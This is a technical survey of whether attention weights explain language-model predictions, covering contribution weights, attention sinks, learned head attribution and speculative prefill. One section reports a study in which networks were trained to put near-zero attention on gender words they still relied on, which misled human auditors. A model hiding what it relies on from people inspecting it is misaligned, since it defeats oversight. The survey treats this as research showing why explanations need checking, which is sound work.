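| Adversary | 50.3 | 93.2 | 59.2 | 70.0 |

The BiLSTM's weights worked better than the ones the simple network learned for itself, so they do pick out informative words. Except on the anaemia records, the adversary's weights were much worse, and on the two movie datasets they were worse than equal weights. (These adversaries were more extreme than the ones in the previous table, with an average similarity of 0.17 or less.)

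This is good evidence that ordinary attention weights aren't arbitrary, and a small case of one network's attention helping another, but it doesn't establish that the weights are faithful. Suppose the adversary's recurrent layers move the information about "waste" to the next word, "of", and its attention head then gives "of" a large weight. That weight correctly shows where the adversary gets its information, but it is useless to a network that receives only the word "of". Weights on informative words do well in this test whether or not the network that produced them relied on those words.

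### Training a network to hide what it uses

Recurrent networks can in fact move information around in this way. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, chose tasks for which certain words are important, then trained networks to give those words little attention. If a is the total attention weight on the forbidden words, they added a penalty to the training objective:

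−λ log(1 − a)

The penalty is 0 if the forbidden words get no weight and grows without limit as their total weight a approaches 1. In one task, the network had to tell physicians from surgeons using their biographies, and the forbidden words were those that indicate gender, such as "she" and "Mr". The researchers had removed most female surgeons and male physicians from the data, so gender was a useful clue. In another task, the network had to identify the person's gender. In a third, it had to judge a movie review followed by an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, and the whole review was forbidden.

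They tested BiLSTMs and BERT, and in BERT they prevented forbidden and permitted words from exchanging information. BERT's attention figures are averages over the heads that feed its prediction. The penalty has λ = 0.1.

| Network and task | Accuracy without the forbidden words | Ordinary training: accuracy | Attention on forbidden words | With the penalty: accuracy | Attention on forbidden words |
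|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, occupation | 93.3% | 96.4% | 50.3% | 96.4% | 0.08% |
| BiLSTM, gender | 63.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 100% | under 0.000001% |
| BiLSTM, review | 49.1% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 60.6% | 0.04% |
| BERT, occupation | 95.0% | 97.2% | 13.9% | 97.2% | 0.01% |
| BERT, gender | 72.8% | 100% | 80.8% | 99.9% | under 0.001% |
| BERT, review | 50.4% | 90.8% | 59.0% | 90.9% | under 0.01% |

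All the networks except the BiLSTM on reviews kept their accuracy, which they couldn't have done without the forbidden words. Pruthi and colleagues then set the remaining attention on gender words to exactly zero in the BiLSTM that identified gender. It was still right more than 99% of the time, so its recurrent layers must have copied the information to other positions. When they did the same to a network without context, its accuracy fell to about 50%. That network had made the vectors of the forbidden words much longer, so that a tiny attention weight was enough.

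The manipulated attention weights also misled people. Three graduate students looked at 50 predictions from the ordinary occupation network with the attention weights highlighted, and said that gender had influenced 66% of them, compared with 0% for the network trained with the penalty. They rated that network's highlights almost as trustworthy as the ordinary network's, 2.67 against 3.00 on a scale from 1 to 4. Three people is a very small sample, but they agreed almost perfectly.

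Low attention on a word therefore isn't evidence that a network ignores the word, at least for an auditor who doesn't know how the developer trained the network. This doesn't mean that ordinary networks hide which words they use, since nothing in ordinary training rewards that.

### Is the disagreement about facts or about a word?

The two sides agree on most of the facts. In these recurrent networks, attention correlates only modestly with other measures of importance. A network can make the same predictions with very different attention weights, even when it learned those weights in training. Ordinary attention weights still contain information about which words are relevant. The main factual dispute is over how easy the alternative weights are to find, and Wiegreffe and Pinter have the better evidence because they trained complete networks.

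Much of the remaining disagreement depends on what "explanation" means. Jain and Wallace expect an explanation to rule out alternatives. If attending to "was" gives the same prediction as attending to "waste", they argue, then saying the network made the prediction because it attended to "waste" is misleading. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that attention provides an explanation, though not the only possible one.

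Both positions make sense. Attention weights describe how a head combined its vectors, but they explain the prediction only if other weights would have changed it. Similarly, suppose Anna takes the bus to work and arrives at nine, and the tram would also have got her there at nine. She did come by bus, but that doesn't explain why she arrived at nine and not at ten.

The other ambiguity is whether an explanation has to be true. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish a faithful explanation, which accurately represents how a model reached its prediction, from a plausible one, which convinces people. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with none. Wiegreffe and Pinter defend attention partly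 by citing definitions of explanation that require only plausibility. That is a fair answer to the claim that attention is never an explanation, but finding out which tokens a model uses requires a faithful explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg also think it is unproductive to ask whether a method is faithful or not, because every explanation simplifies and someone will always find a counterexample. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs. The diabetes results show why this is useful, since attention is fairly informative for patients who have the disease, where a few words in their records indicate it, and much less informative for patients who don't.

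### Why use attention at all?

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, ask why anyone who wants to know which input words mattered would choose attention, when other methods exist for exactly that purpose. They describe three kinds:

- Gradient methods measure how the output responds to changes in each word's vector. Some multiply the gradient by the vector itself, because a model can be sensitive to changes in a word that contributes little as it stands.
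- Propagation methods start from the output and divide it among the inputs, going backwards layer by layer.
- Occlusion methods delete or blank out words and measure the effect.

These methods all account for the whole computation, from the input words to the prediction. Attention weights describe one step in the middle, after the vectors have already mixed. Bastings and Filippova find it ironic that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients when they could use the gradients themselves. Ease of use is a weak reason to prefer attention, since a gradient takes about one line of code and one additional backward pass through the model.

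Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that the alternatives to attention also have problems. Deleting a word can produce a text unlike any the model saw in training, so the output may change because the text is odd rather than because the word mattered. Some gradient methods give unreliable results. A list of scores, one per word, can't show that two words matter only in combination. Occlusion also requires a separate run for every word, which is impractical for a prompt of 100,000 tokens. These problems are reasons to check one method against another, but they don't make attention the most faithful choice.

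A better defence is that the studies in this debate tested attention on tasks where it matters least. Bastings and Filippova report that Vashishth and colleagues (2019) found that random attention weights hardly hurt text classifiers, whereas equal weights badly hurt machine translation. But they also cite Ding and colleagues (2019), who found that gradient-based methods matched words with their translations better than attention did, even though translation is the task where researchers first used attention as an explanation.

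### Making attention more faithful

If attention weights fail to explain predictions because each word's vector retains too little information about that word, training can counteract the problem. Tutek and Šnajder added a penalty on the squared distance between each word's original vector and its vector after the recurrent layers. On IMDb, the penalty reduced F1 only from 88.3 to 87.1, but shuffling the attention weights then lowered F1 by 43.3 points, compared with 13.4 without the penalty. The predictions therefore depended much more on the weights. The researchers acknowledge that this dependence is necessary for faithful attention but doesn't guarantee it.

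Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, multiplied each word's contribution by a learned score that doesn't depend on context. They tested five kinds of network, including BERT with an extra attention layer on top, and deleted words until the decision changed. With one type of attention, they had to delete an average of 44% of the words when they ranked them by ordinary attention weights, and 39% with the new method. When they ranked words by attention multiplied by its gradient, the new method reduced the figure from 32% to 17%. So it mostly improved a ranking that isn't based on attention alone. When they ranked words only by attention, the new method made deleting the top-ranked word slightly less likely to change the decision.

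Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, also made a recurrent network's attention more faithful by training it to attend to the words that annotators had marked as reasons for their judgement. This training made the network's predictions more accurate too.

These results may not carry over to large language models, which have thousands of heads and have not had this kind of training. A preliminary experiment by Tutek and Šnajder suggests that attention weights explain predictions less well in deeper networks. Shuffling the weights on IMDb lowered their ordinary network's performance by 13.4 points with one recurrent layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a language model's attention to an instruction not to use a certain word was nearly the same whether or not it used the word. In *Relational Intervention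 During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026), the intervention that received the most attention had no effect on the model's behaviour.

### Equally good models can attend to different words

Training starts from random parameters, so two networks with the same design and data can end up different. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight networks that differed only in the random seed that sets these parameters, and compared their attention. The weights were surprisingly stable on SST but varied widely on the diabetes records of patients without the disease, probably because those patients' records contain no decisive words to attend to.

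This variation matters when comparing a small model with a large one. If two equally good large models with different seeds agree on only 80% of their top tokens, a small model that agrees with one of them on 80% matches it as well as the other large model does. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much of a disagreement is due to size. The baseline is rarely available for large language models, because developers normally release only one model of each size. For small networks, the copies with λ = 0 give a rough estimate, with similarities of 0.86 to 0.94, but networks that aren't trained to copy each other's predictions may differ more.

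A difference in attention is harder to interpret. Jacovi and Goldberg identify an assumption behind much of this research, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. On that assumption, a method that gives different explanations for two models with the same predictions must be unfaithful, so variation between seeds is evidence against attention as an explanation. But models can reach the same answer in different ways, and their attention weights might then differ and still explain each model correctly.

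Deleting words can help tell these cases apart. Suppose one network gives the most weight to "dull" and another to "waste", and both classify the review as negative. If deleting "dull" changes only the first network's prediction and deleting "waste" changes only the second's, the weights reflect a real difference between the networks. If deleting "waste" changes both predictions and deleting "dull" changes neither, both networks depend on "waste" and the first one's attention weights are misleading.

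## What do attention weights miss in large language models?

Attention weights leave out much of what gives a token its influence in a large language model, including the size and direction of its value vector and everything the model does before and after a head adds these vectors up. Correcting the weights for the value vectors gives a better guide to which vectors matter inside the model. The best guide to which parts of a prompt matter is a combination of attention weights from different heads, using removal experiments to learn how much each head should count. This combination predicts the effect of removing text about as well as methods that run dozens of removals for every answer.

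### From a weight to a prediction

A token's attention weight is only one of several things that determine how much the token affects the prediction. Its value vector may be short, and the output projection, the matrix that follows the head, can remove some directions. The outputs of different heads can cancel out. The layer adds their sum to the residual stream, the running vector at each position, which changes little if it is much longer than the sum. The feed-forward part can then amplify or suppress what the heads added, and every later layer repeats these steps. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023) extends the analysis of attention to the feed-forward parts and finds that they also change how much each input token contributes to the resulting vectors.

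By layer 20, the vector at the position of "Lyon" also contains information that earlier layers mixed in from other tokens, so an attention weight of 0.5 on that position is not a weight of 0.5 on the word. Attention rollout is meant to trace this mixing, but it leaves out the value vectors and feed-forward layers.

### Taking the value vectors into account

Suppose a head attends to four tokens with these weights and value vectors. The numbers are invented, and the vectors are shown after the output projection.

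| Token | Attention weight | Value vector | Weight × vector | Length of the product | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start token (sink) | 0.7 | (−0.2, 0) | (−0.14, 0) | 0.14 | −0.39 |
| Lyon | 0.1 | (5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0.50 | 1.39 |
| coat | 0.1 | (0, 4) | (0, 0.4) | 0.40 | 0 |
| noon | 0.1 | (0, −4) | (0, −0.4) | 0.40 | 0 |

The head's output is the sum of the products, (0.36, 0). "Lyon" has a seventh of the sink's attention weight, but its product is more than three times as long as the sink's.

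In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi and colleagues proposed norm-based analysis, which ranks tokens by the length of the product of each token's attention weight and its vector. In BERT, they found that separator tokens with large weights tend to have short vectors, with a rank correlation of −0.69. For ordinary words and other tokens, the correlation was only −0.06. They also found that BERT reduces the influence of common words by shortening their vectors, which the weights alone don't show. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector (rarer words had longer ones), but only 0.06 with its attention weight.

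The correction also helped match German words with their English translations inside a translation model. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with attention weights and 25.0% with lengths. Averaged over all layers, the error rates were 68.5% and 60.4% respectively, so most layers matched words poorly with either measure.

Length ignores direction, however. In the example, "coat" and "noon" have long products that cancel out exactly. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore include the direction as well:

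c = α · (‖v‖ / ‖o‖) · cos(v, o)

Here α is the attention weight, v is the value vector after the output projection, and o is the output of the whole layer, which has only one head in the example. The cosine is positive if the token pushes the output in its final direction, and negative if it pushes the other way. For "Lyon", the formula gives 0.1 × 5/0.36 × 1 = 1.39. The contribution weights of all tokens and heads at a position add up to 1.

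A token with a contribution weight of 0 can still affect the output. Setting the vector of "coat" to zero would change the output from (0.36, 0) to (0.36, −0.4), because "coat" would no longer cancel "noon". The output would move by 0.40, which is exactly the length of the product. So the formula alone doesn't show which measure better predicts the effect of removing a token, and Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested this.

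### Do contribution weights find the tokens that matter?

They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, on school mathematics problems and educational web pages. They averaged each token's score over all later positions, set the value vectors of either the highest- or lowest-scoring tokens to zero in every layer, and measured the change in perplexity. If the scoring method is good, perplexity should rise a lot when the highest-scoring tokens are zeroed and very little when the lowest-scoring ones are.

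Cunningham and Muça Cirone compared attention weights, two versions corrected for length, and the absolute value of the contribution weights. Contribution weights did best in both tests and plain attention did worst, apart from a brief deviation in the DeepSeek model on web pages. Adding the direction brought the largest improvement. On multiple-choice and similar tasks, Llama 3.1 8B also kept its accuracy at higher removal rates when contribution weights were used to choose the tokens.

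They also measured how much of the variation in contribution weights each factor explains in Llama 3.1 8B:

| Factors | First token | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 8% | 45% |
| Attention weight × length | 16% | 58% |
| Attention weight × direction | 61% | 83% |
| Length × direction | 73% | 2% |

These figures show where the variation comes from, but they aren't evidence that the measure is faithful. All three factors together would explain 100% of the variation by definition.

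The removal tests are better evidence, but they have two limitations. First, they remove vectors inside the attention heads and leave the words in the prompt. If an earlier layer has moved the content of "Lyon" to the full stop, the full stop can correctly get a high score, but we can't tell from that score which word the answer depends on.

Second, the main tests protect sinks from removal. Without that protection, the models collapsed immediately when the tokens with the most attention were removed, but declined more smoothly when the tokens with the highest contribution weights were removed. But contribution weights can rank sinks too low. Qwen3-8B has several sinks, and most of the measures put them among the least important tokens, so removing the lowest-ranked tokens hurt performance early.

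### What attention sinks do

The example shows how a sink can contribute little and still be necessary. Setting its value vector to zero only changes the output from (0.36, 0) to (0.5, 0). But if the head can't attend to the sink, the softmax divides the sink's weight among the other three tokens, raising each of their weights from 0.1 to 0.33. The output becomes (1.67, 0), more than four times as long as the original.

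Norm-based analysis and contribution weights both treat the attention weights as fixed, so they leave out a token's effect on those weights. Gradients include this effect. In the one-layer model that Lopardo and colleagues analyse, a token's gradient has one term for its value vector and another for its effect on the attention weights.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token gets 71% of the attention on average but makes only 14% of the contribution. In the 1B model, the figures are 63% and 24%. (The paper lists the same figures for the 3B model as for the 8B model, so one of the two rows may be a mistake.)

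Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that sinks actively suppress information. The value vectors of ordinary tokens point in slightly similar directions, with an average cosine of about 0.2, while the sink's vector has a cosine of about −0.2 with theirs. It therefore subtracts from what the other tokens have in common. If a head gives the sink a weight α, the length of its output is roughly

√(α²s² + 2α(1 − α)γ + (1 − α)²κ²)

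where s is the length of the sink's value vector, κ the length of the other tokens' weighted average, and γ the dot product of the two. Suppose s is 0.4, κ is 1 and the cosine between the two vectors is −0.5, which makes γ −0.2. The output is then shortest, at 0.28, when the sink gets 77% of the weight. At 100%, it is 0.40. So a head comes closest to adding nothing when it still gives other tokens some weight.

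To test whether this matters, the researchers gradually shortened the sink's value vector in layers 2 to 30 of Llama 3.1 8B. Perplexity rose steadily, so the vector does contribute to the model's predictions. They attribute this to the sink cancelling noise that would otherwise build up from many small attention weights. That is plausible, but a model trained with a certain vector would probably do worse without it, whatever the vector's purpose. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) describes the sink's contribution more neutrally, as a shared bias that heads add to the output at every position.

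In many models, this bias contains no information about the prompt. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that the first token never receives information from other tokens through attention. If every text begins with the same start token, that token's value vectors are therefore the same for every text, and only the attention weight on them varies.

In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) created sinks at arbitrary positions by changing which tokens a position could attend to or by increasing the variance of its vector. Sinks later in a text can contain information from earlier tokens, so a sink isn't necessarily empty. *BOS Summary* (2026), which covers models that also process images, cites evidence that some sinks encode global information about the input.

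### Does a high score mean that a token supports the answer?

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often attention weights mislead because they are never negative, even for inputs that count against the answer. They removed or masked the word or image region with the largest absolute score and checked how the model's confidence in its original answer changed. If the score is positive but confidence rises instead of falling, the explanation has the wrong sign, which they call a faithfulness violation.

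Suppose a review praises the "good service" but calls the food "horrible garbage", and a model classifies it as negative. Even if "good" has the highest attention weight, it probably counts against that answer, so removing it would make the model more confident that the review is negative.

The researchers also multiplied each attention weight by the gradient of the prediction with respect to that weight. The table shows how often each score had the wrong sign:

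| Score | Yelp reviews | AG News | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × gradient, ignoring its sign | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Attention × sign of the gradient only | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

The size and the sign of the gradient both help, and together they remove most of the errors. Correcting attention for the length of the vectors doesn't solve the problem, because lengths, like attention weights, are never negative. Liu and colleagues found that this correction and plain attention did worst among the attention-based methods. Other common faithfulness tests barely detected the violations, because they remove many items at once, which hides an error in the top-ranked one.

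Contribution weights have a sign, but it describes a token's effect on the layer's output, not on the model's answer. A token can reinforce the output of a layer that makes the answer less likely, so these signs would need a separate test.

The researchers tested recurrent and convolutional networks for text, and several systems that answer questions about images, including two transformers. None was a current language model. Violations became more common as the researchers added layers, so there is little reason to expect plain attention to do better in a model with 80 layers.

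The sign of a token's effect matters less for shortening a prompt than for explaining an answer, because a shorter prompt may need to keep tokens that push toward the answer and tokens that push away from it to produce the same answer.

### Models whose attention ignores the text

An attention pattern can also be useful to a model even if it contains no information about the text. Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025), in *Deconstructing Attention*, trained language models with 500 million parameters whose attention weights were the same for every text. They computed the queries and keys from random vectors or from one fixed passage, and only the value vectors from the actual text. In another model, they removed attention, so tokens couldn't exchange information.

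The table shows average accuracy on seven language tasks, perplexity on Wikipedia text, and accuracy on LAMBADA. Guessing gives an average accuracy of 39.9% on the seven tasks. In LAMBADA, a model must use a long passage to predict the passage's last word.

| Attention | Seven tasks | Perplexity | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51.9% | 38.1 | 22.9% |
| Same weights for every text, from a passage | 50.0% | 79.1 | 1.4% |
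| Same weights for every text, from random vectors | 48.0% | 84.8 | 1.3% |
| None | 40.0% | 993.5 | 0% |
| Same weights from a passage in every other layer, standard in the rest | 52.6% | 38.5 | 20.3% |

The models with fixed weights keep more than 92% of the standard model's accuracy on the seven tasks, but guessing alone would reach 77% of it. Their lead over guessing is 68 to 84% of the standard model's. They also fail almost completely on LAMBADA, so attention has to adapt to the text when a model must find something specific in it.

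The last row is the most relevant to interpreting attention weights. Half the layers in that model have attention weights that carry no information about the text, yet the model does about as well as the standard one. It still relies on those layers, because its accuracy fell to chance when Xue and colleagues removed them after training.

These are small models with an artificial design, so we can't conclude from them that half the layers of an ordinary model have uninformative weights. But ordinary models have heads that, for almost any text, attend to an attention sink or to the token a fixed distance back. Averaging over all heads mixes their weights with those of heads that attend to relevant content.

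### Learning which heads to count

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, give every head its own coefficient instead of averaging them. Their method, AT2, scores a part s of the prompt as

score(s) = Σ θₕ Aₕ(s)

Aₕ(s) is the attention weight that head h gives to all tokens in s, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and θₕ is the head's coefficient. For Llama 3.1 8B, that makes 1,024 coefficients. The researchers learn them from removals:

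1. The model answers 2,000 prompts.
2. For each answer, they mask a random half or so of the tokens in every layer and record how likely the model still is to give the same answer. They do this 32 times.
3. They choose the coefficients so that the total score of the remaining tokens correlates as closely as possible with that likelihood, on a logit scale.

This takes 64,000 runs of the model, but only once. After that, a new answer needs no removals at all.

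Suppose one head gives three passages attention weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Averaging the two heads ranks the third passage highest, at 0.50, compared with 0.35 for the first. If removals show that the first head is informative and the second is not, AT2 might learn coefficients of 1 and 0.1. The weighted scores are then 0.61, 0.21 and 0.28, so the first passage ranks highest.

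Attention heads in real models differ in this way. The researchers gave Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini a report containing three distances, 27, 21 and 25 yards, and asked for the length of a football player's shortest field goal. One head in layer 19 attended strongly to all three distances, while two other heads attended to seemingly unrelated words.

The AT2 paper tests the method on Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini, on tasks such as summarizing news articles and answering questions from several documents. One test removed the five highest-scoring parts of the text and measured how much less likely the answer became. Another removed random parts and used a rank correlation to compare the predicted effects with the real ones. AT2 consistently beat average attention and gradients. It did about as well as fitting a separate model to many removals for each answer, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average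 attention did poorly. It also worked for finding which intermediate thoughts led a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, to its final answer.

Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions did about as well as those learned from the task itself, and coefficients trained on single tokens also worked for sentences. Scoring an answer took less than half as long as running the model once, while removal-based methods needed at least 32 runs for similar quality.

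Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to shorten prompts. Each HotpotQA question requires information from two passages, which are mixed with irrelevant ones. Keeping only the passages that AT2 ranked highest improved the answers compared with the full prompt. The improvement was larger than when passages were ranked by average attention or by 32 removals per question. Better answers don't prove that a ranking is more faithful, since a method could also improve them by dropping a distracting passage that the model had used.

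Like other methods that score each passage separately, AT2 can't show that two passages matter only together, or that either of two is enough. Attention also contributes to the probabilities of all possible next tokens. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 50% and "dog" 40%, it will probably attend to evidence for both, even though it writes only one.

### Raw, corrected and learned scores

Raw attention is an unreliable guide to what a large language model depends on. Attention averaged over heads works fairly well for some models and badly for others, and you can't tell which from the weights alone. Contribution weights did better in all four models tested, but that evidence is about vectors inside the model. For parts of the prompt, AT2 has the strongest evidence, because it was trained and tested by masking those parts throughout the model.

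These studies don't compare AT2 with contribution weights, and the two might work better together. AT2 could learn coefficients for contribution weights instead of attention weights, which would correct for both the value vectors and the usefulness of each head.

AT2's success doesn't show that a small model can stand in for a large one. Its coefficients belong to the attention heads of one model and predict how removing parts of the prompt changes that same model's output. The heads with the largest coefficients are also in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread throughout Llama 3.1 8B. The same method could train a small model's coefficients on the effects of removals in the large model, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues didn't try this. Training would require many runs of the large model, but afterwards the small model alone could rank the parts of a prompt.

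## Can a large model answer from the tokens a small model selects?

Large models can often answer questions about a long text after reading only a tenth of it, selected by a small model. This works well when the answer is in one or a few places, and badly when the task depends on the whole text. The small model doesn't have to come from the same family as the large one. But some published scores are too close to chance to prove much. A good answer also shows only that the selected text was sufficient, not that the two models attend to the same tokens.

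### How speculative prefill works

In speculative prefill, a draft model reads the whole prompt so that the target model has to read only part of it. Liu and colleagues select that part as follows:

1. The draft model writes up to eight tokens of an answer. Each prompt token's score is its largest attention weight in any head or layer, averaged over the written tokens.
2. A moving average over neighbouring tokens smooths the scores.
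3. The method divides the prompt into chunks and keeps those with the highest average scores, up to the chosen keep rate.
4. The target model reads the kept tokens, numbered by their positions in the full prompt, and writes the answer.

Suppose the draft model has three heads and writes two tokens. "Lyon" gets weights of 0.02, 0.60 and 0.01 from the first written token, and 0.03, 0.20 and 0.05 from the second. Its score is the average of the two maxima, 0.60 and 0.20, which is 0.40. Averaging all six weights would give only 0.15. Taking the maxima therefore lets a token score highly even if only one head attends to it strongly.

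Liu and colleagues choose whole chunks because neighbouring tokens tend to be similarly important, so averaging their scores reduces noise. But averaging can hide an isolated clue. If one token in a chunk of 32 scores 0.40 and the others each score 0.01, the chunk's average is 0.022, and it ranks below a chunk in which every token scores 0.03.

Smoothing helps when a sentence crosses the border between two chunks. With a moving average over 13 tokens, a high score on the last token of a chunk also raises the scores of the first six tokens of the next one, so both parts of the sentence are more likely to be kept.

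The selected tokens keep their original position numbers, which preserves the distances between them. If a prompt has ten tokens, numbered 0 to 9, and the method keeps tokens 0, 1, 3, 6 and 7, the answer still starts at 10. Liu and colleagues found this essential, especially for tasks that involve retrieval or counting.

The researchers estimate that the 8B draft model needs 14% of the compute that the 70B target model needs to read a prompt, and 3% of what the 405B model needs. If the target model reads only the 10% of tokens that the draft model selects, the two models together need about 24% of the original compute for the 70B model and 13% for the 405B model. The first token of the answer could therefore arrive at most about 4 times as fast with the 70B model and 7.7 times as fast with the 405B model. For the 405B model, the researchers measured a speed-up of 7.66 times.

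### What a large model can do with a tenth of the text

RULER is a set of artificial tasks of adjustable length. The tasks include retrieving a fact hidden in unrelated text, following a chain of variables that refer to one another, answering questions about documents, and finding the most common words (aggregation). The table shows the scores of Llama 3.1 70B with the full prompt and with the 10% of it that the 8B model selected.

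| Task | 4,000 tokens: full | 10% | 32,000 tokens: full | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| Chains of variables | 100.0 | 89.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Questions | 76.9 | 75.2 | 69.8 | 72.6 |
| Aggregation | 99.7 | 77.9 | 96.9 | 70.0 |

The retrieval scores can't be luck, because a random tenth of the text would contain a given fact only about 10% of the time. But the question in a retrieval task usually repeats a key phrase that appears right next to the answer, so an ordinary text search might find the answer too.

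Performance on aggregation tasks suffers because the answer depends on every occurrence of a word. A random tenth of the text might even work better than the tokens selected by attention, because it would roughly preserve the relative frequencies of words, which attention-based selection need not do.

On LongBench, a collection of tasks with real documents and code, the 405B model kept most of its quality with 10% of the tokens when it answered questions about documents or learned a task from examples. Its summaries got worse as the researchers dropped more of the text. This fits the RULER results, because a summary draws on the whole document.

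Liu and colleagues also compared speculative prefill with two simple methods that select the sentences most similar in meaning to the question. For the 70B model, speculative prefill did better on most tasks at the same keep rate, but weaknesses in the simple methods made them somewhat easier to beat. One treats the last sentence of the prompt as the question, which fails when the question is somewhere else. The other needs the question supplied separately, and a request for a summary contains little to search for.

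### Compressible, noisy and information-dense prompts

Liu and colleagues sort prompts into three types by what happens when they remove tokens:

- With a *compressible* prompt, the answers stay about as good. This is common in long documents.
- With a *noisy* prompt, the answers get better. The researchers suspect that the removed tokens were distracting the model.
- With an *information-dense* prompt, the answers get worse. Many short prompts are of this type, such as a mathematics problem in which every number matters.

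These types describe results, so a user can't use them to decide in advance how much of a prompt to remove. They also depend on the question. The same novel may be compressible if the question is who stole the necklace, and information-dense if the question is which name occurs most often. Liu and colleagues used a fixed keep rate for each task and left automatic selection of the rate to later work.

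The method in *LongAttnComp* (2026) adds chunks in order of their scores and stops when they account for a certain share of the total score or reach a limit of 16,000 tokens. On one RULER retrieval task, it kept only about 2,000 tokens on average, and every answer was correct. On other tasks, ignoring the scores and always filling the limit works better, so users still need to know what kind of task they have.

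Any sensible way of removing irrelevant text can apparently help some models, so an improvement on a noisy prompt is not evidence that the draft model's attention is especially informative. In *LongBench v2*, Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024) selected text by its similarity in meaning to the question, without using any model's attention. Qwen2.5-72B scored 4.1 points higher with 32,000 tokens of selected text than with 128,000 tokens of the original.

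### Drafts from another family

Many large models have no small model in the same family to serve as a draft model. *Cross-Family Speculative Prefill* therefore tests draft models from other developers. It uses the same scores, with chunks of 32 tokens, or 128 for code. The method converts the selected chunks back into text, marks each omission with a marker such as "[...]", and tokenizes the result with the target model's tokenizer.

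The target model then numbers the tokens consecutively, as if none had been removed. The researchers found that this hardly affected accuracy, although Liu and colleagues had found that keeping the original positions was essential. The markers may explain part of the difference, because they show where the gaps are.

LongBench v2, the test by Bai and colleagues, has 503 multiple-choice questions about long documents, dialogues and code. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

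| Target model | Draft model | Keep rate | Selected text | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 1B | 25% | 29.4 | 31.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-1.7B | 25% | 29.6 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-1.7B | 25% | 31.8 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.2 1B | 25% | 28.4 | 29.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 54.1 | 58.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-4B | 6% | 53.3 | 58.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-1.7B | 6% | 47.9 | 58.3 |

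The researchers conclude that the target models mostly keep 90 to 100% of their performance, and that a draft model from another family works about as well as one from the same family.

### How much do these scores prove?

The results for the two 8B models are weak evidence. Every question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. Bai and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B scored 30.0% with the documents and 25.8% without them. Reading the documents therefore raises this model's score by only about four or five points, and a bad selection could lower it by no more than that.

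With 503 questions, a score near 30% has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7/503), or about 2 points. Llama 3.1 8B's scores with the two drafts differ by 0.2 points, or one question, and both are eight or nine questions below its score with the full prompt. The model keeps 95% of its full-prompt score with the Qwen draft, but it would still keep 83% without any document.

DeepSeek-R1 is a much better test because it scores far above the 25% expected from guessing. If we subtract 25 points from every score, it keeps 87% of its performance with the Llama draft, 85% with Qwen3-4B and 69% with Qwen3-1.7B. These figures may still be too high, since a strong model can do better than guessing without the documents, as GPT-4o did when it scored 33.1%.

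The choice of draft model matters. Qwen3-1.7B was 31 questions behind the Llama draft, and raising its keep rate from 6% to 10% didn't help. The prompts average 248,000 tokens, and the researchers attribute the gap between the two Qwen drafts to how much text each can handle, which is 32,000 tokens for Qwen3-1.7B and 262,000 for Qwen3-4B. This is plausible, but model size could also explain the gap, because Qwen3-4B is the larger of the two. Llama 3.1 8B, which is larger still, did slightly better than Qwen3-4B although it can handle only about half as much text.

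DeepSeek-R1 accepts at most 128,000 tokens, so even its "full" prompt can't have contained all of the longest documents. That may be why using the text selected by the Llama draft didn't seem to lower the score on documents of more than 128,000 words, where it was 60.2 with the selected text and 59.3 with the full prompt. On documents of 32,000 to 128,000 words, using the selected text lowered the score from 54.4 to 45.6.

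The loss is clearer on Code Debug, where a model has to find the function with a deliberate error in a large program. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 74.4% with the full prompt to 70.3% with 30% of the tokens and 62.4% with 15%. These questions also have four options, so with 15% of the tokens the model lost about a quarter of its lead over guessing. The researchers suspect that finding an error takes details from many parts of a program, including parts that get little attention. In the example they print, several excerpts break off in the middle of a line, which probably makes debugging harder.

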